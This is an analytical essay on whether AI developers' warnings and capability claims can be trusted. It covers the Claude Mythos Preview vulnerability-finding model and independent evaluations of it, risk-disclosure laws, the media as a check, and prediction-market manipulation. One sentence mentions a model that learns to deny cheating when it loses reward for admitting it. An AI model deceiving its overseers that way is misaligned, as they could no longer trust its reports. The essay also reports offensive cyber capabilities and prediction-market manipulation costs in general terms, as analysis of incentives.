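*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers the accusation in its title by looking at people with different incentives. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 50%. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, runs a $3 billion AI company but says he isn't worried.

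Some people have also risked money to give their warnings. Anyone can state a probability without losing anything, but Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by leaving OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticize it. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are accurate. The experts disagree so widely that some of them must be badly wrong, and researchers who learn from one another can share a mistake. Even a chief executive who sincerely fears future AI may overstate what this year's model can do.

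### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company said it did not plan to release the model generally. Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

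Skeptics saw Anthropic's report on Mythos as an advertisement. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who objected that Anthropic was praising a model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responds to complaints that his own coverage had been alarmist and says he is "50/50" on the question.

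The announcement did cost Anthropic something. The company gave up sales by holding the model back, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. But it gave up those sales for only about two months, until it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on June 9 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Anthropic also made some of its claims checkable. It described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others it published a hash, a short code computed from a secret text. When Anthropic reveals the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A hash can't show how serious a flaw is or how much people helped the model find it. In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws.

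In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports from its own tests that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

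In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two abilities that the announcement had combined, one of which is exploiting a known flaw. Epoch AI merged about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. One of the four benchmarks that contributed most to this result was Anthropic's own. According to the review, some people had seen no advance over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

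The other ability is finding flaws, and the gain there was unclear. In May, 21 major organizations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in an average period of 2025, but they were probably also spending far more on the search. If the number of flaws found rises in line with spending, spending 3.6 times as much would have produced the same increase without a better model. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, but that its advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

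Reviews like this one give developers a stronger incentive to be honest, because they can expose an exaggeration within months instead of decades. They also help honest developers, since readers have more reason to believe their next warning.

The incentive is uneven, though, because some exaggerations are easier to catch than others. Suppose reviewers catch half of all exaggerations about exploiting flaws but only one in twenty about finding them. By the honesty condition, the gain needed to tempt a developer to exaggerate is then ten times as large for exploiting flaws as for finding them. Reviews therefore give developers a reason to make their boldest claims about whatever is hardest to measure.

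Reviews also discourage hype more than they discourage understatement. Epoch AI had benchmark scores to work with because Anthropic had let outsiders use the model. If a developer keeps a model internal and hides its danger, reviewers have nothing to test.

### The legal cost of a misstatement

SB 53, an American law in force since January 2026, penalizes developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements reasonably and in good faith. A developer that materially changes its safety framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that the law should require a list of changes too, because a justification can explain why a framework changed without listing every change.

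New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

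The federal government is relying on voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The companies will hire their own auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform there.

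These fines are tiny compared with what a developer can gain. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). If a misstatement raised that value by 0.01%, shareholders would gain $175 million. Even if regulators were certain to catch it, a $1 million fine would take back less than 1% of the gain. Unlike the company with capped losses, a developer this large could pay a much bigger fine than the law imposes.

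Investors' lawsuits may deter misstatements more effectively. Shareholders can sue a listed company for losses caused by a materially false statement, so the penalty grows with the amount they lose. But these lawsuits mainly protect investors. A company could understate a danger to outsiders without its shareholders ever losing money.

Another lawsuit could penalize companies for any warning about AI, true or false. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If such suits succeed, executives will have a reason to say less about danger, just as a model learns to deny cheating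 if it loses reward for admitting it. Any warnings they still gave would be more believable, because they would clearly be speaking against their own interests.

### Journalists as a check on developers

Bad publicity could hurt a developer more than a fine would. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which the media are the only check. Developers can make safe products, which cost more, or unsafe ones. Users can adopt every product, refuse every product, follow a careless news outlet that guesses at random, or pay for a careful one that is usually right. In each population, strategies that earn more become more common.

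If every user follows a careful outlet that is right with probability q, a safe developer makes a sale with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. Making safe products then pays if

(2q − 1) × value of a sale > extra cost of safety.

With q = 0.9 and a sale worth 0.4, developers will therefore accept an extra cost of up to 0.32. But users won't always pay for careful news. In one of the paper's examples, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.05 for the news. These payoffs imply that paying is better than adopting every product only if more than about 12% of developers are unsafe, and better than refusing every product only if fewer than about 70% are unsafe.

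The market can therefore cycle, as the faking game could. When nearly all products are safe, users stop paying for news and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then multiply until users start paying again. If too few developers are safe to begin with, users may refuse every product, so developers have no reason to make safe ones. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% of them led to this collapse. When they added occasional random changes of strategy, populations could escape it.

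News outlets have their own interests as well. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, let commentators choose whether to investigate a developer or just guess. Their equations imply that investigating pays if

share of users who listen × chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating.

If everyone listens and half of all guesses are wrong, the reward and the penalty must add up to more than twice the cost. When both were low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

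Commentators can earn that reward, or suffer that penalty, only if the audience learns who was right. The audience can quickly learn whether a chatbot leaks its users' conversations, but a commentator who guesses whether AI will cause a disaster within 20 years loses almost nothing. The media are therefore likely to be better at checking claims like those about Mythos Preview than at checking stated probabilities of extinction. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues point out that their model covers only harm to users, so it doesn't show that the media would restrain a developer whose products mostly harm other people.

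### When manipulation makes a forecast better

Prediction markets reward people directly for being right. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Someone who wants the public to believe a different probability can trade to move the price.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, showed that attempts to manipulate a prediction market can make its forecast more accurate. In their model, the other traders know that a manipulator may be present but are unsure what price the manipulator wants. They correct for the manipulator's expected effect on the price, as the audience does in signal jamming. The unpredictable part of the manipulation makes the price wrong more often, so informed traders can earn more by correcting it, which gives more traders a reason to become informed.

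An original calculation, using standard formulas for this kind of market, shows how much this can help. Let σ be the standard deviation of all uninformed trading, including the manipulator's. If N traders are informed and the initial uncertainty has a variance of 1, each of them earns σ/((N + 1)√N) on average, and the price leaves 1/(N + 1) of the variance unexplained. Suppose becoming informed costs a trader 0.19.

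| Spread of uninformed trading, σ | Traders who become informed | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% |
| 4 | 6 | 14% |

If only two people could ever become informed, 33% of the uncertainty would remain no matter how large σ was. Manipulation improves the forecast only by attracting additional informed traders.

Laboratory tests partly support the theory. In *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter offered some volunteers a bonus for high prices. Those volunteers bid more, but the other traders allowed for this and prices were no less accurate. In *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* (2013), Deck, Lin and Porter gave manipulators more money and a single aim, and found that they could ruin the market's forecasts and mislead people who relied on those forecasts. In *Manipulation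 and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (2022), Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that suspicion of manipulation made decision-makers use prices too little, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### How long a false price lasts

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation on Manifold, a site with a very large number of small markets. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose whether to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to manipulate when a market had more traders and more activity, and when its question also appeared on another site. A second experiment, with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars, had broadly similar results.

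In an earlier experiment on horse races, Colin Camerer found almost the opposite. He placed large random bets and then canceled them, and their effects seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racing bettors may already have agreed on what the odds should be, because races are repeated. On Manifold, the price was still plausible after a 5-point change, so traders may have assumed that whoever moved it had information.

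In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders expect manipulation and can profit from looking for it. These results show that many real markets have too few such traders, though they don't refute the model. Manipulating those markets is also cheap. Manifold sets prices with a formula that depends on how many "yes" and "no" shares the market holds in reserve. If it holds 1,000 of each, the price is 50%, and a manipulator can raise it to 55% by spending about 106 units. The manipulator gets 201 "yes" shares in return, which are worth 100.5 units on average if the true probability is 50%. The manipulation therefore costs only about 5 units on average if nobody trades against it.

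Even a market with well-informed traders can fail if a manipulator has far more at stake than those traders can bet. Suppose the true probability of an event is 30%, and a company wants the price to stay at 10%. Informed traders have $1 million between them, enough to buy 10 million shares at 10 cents each. The company can hold the price down by selling them all of those shares, at an average loss of 20 cents each, or $2 million in total. That loss would be small for a company that could gain $175 million from slightly better news about its risks.

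Long delays also discourage informed traders. If the event would not be settled for 20 years, a share bought for 10 cents would still pay 30 cents on average. But 10 cents invested elsewhere at 6% a year would grow to 32 cents, so traders would have no reason to correct a price that was a third of what it should be. A trader who expected AI to kill everyone would also gain nothing by betting on it, because they would not be alive to collect. Prediction markets are therefore more useful for questions that someone can settle soon, such as whether a model will pass a particular test next year, than for the probability of a disaster decades away.
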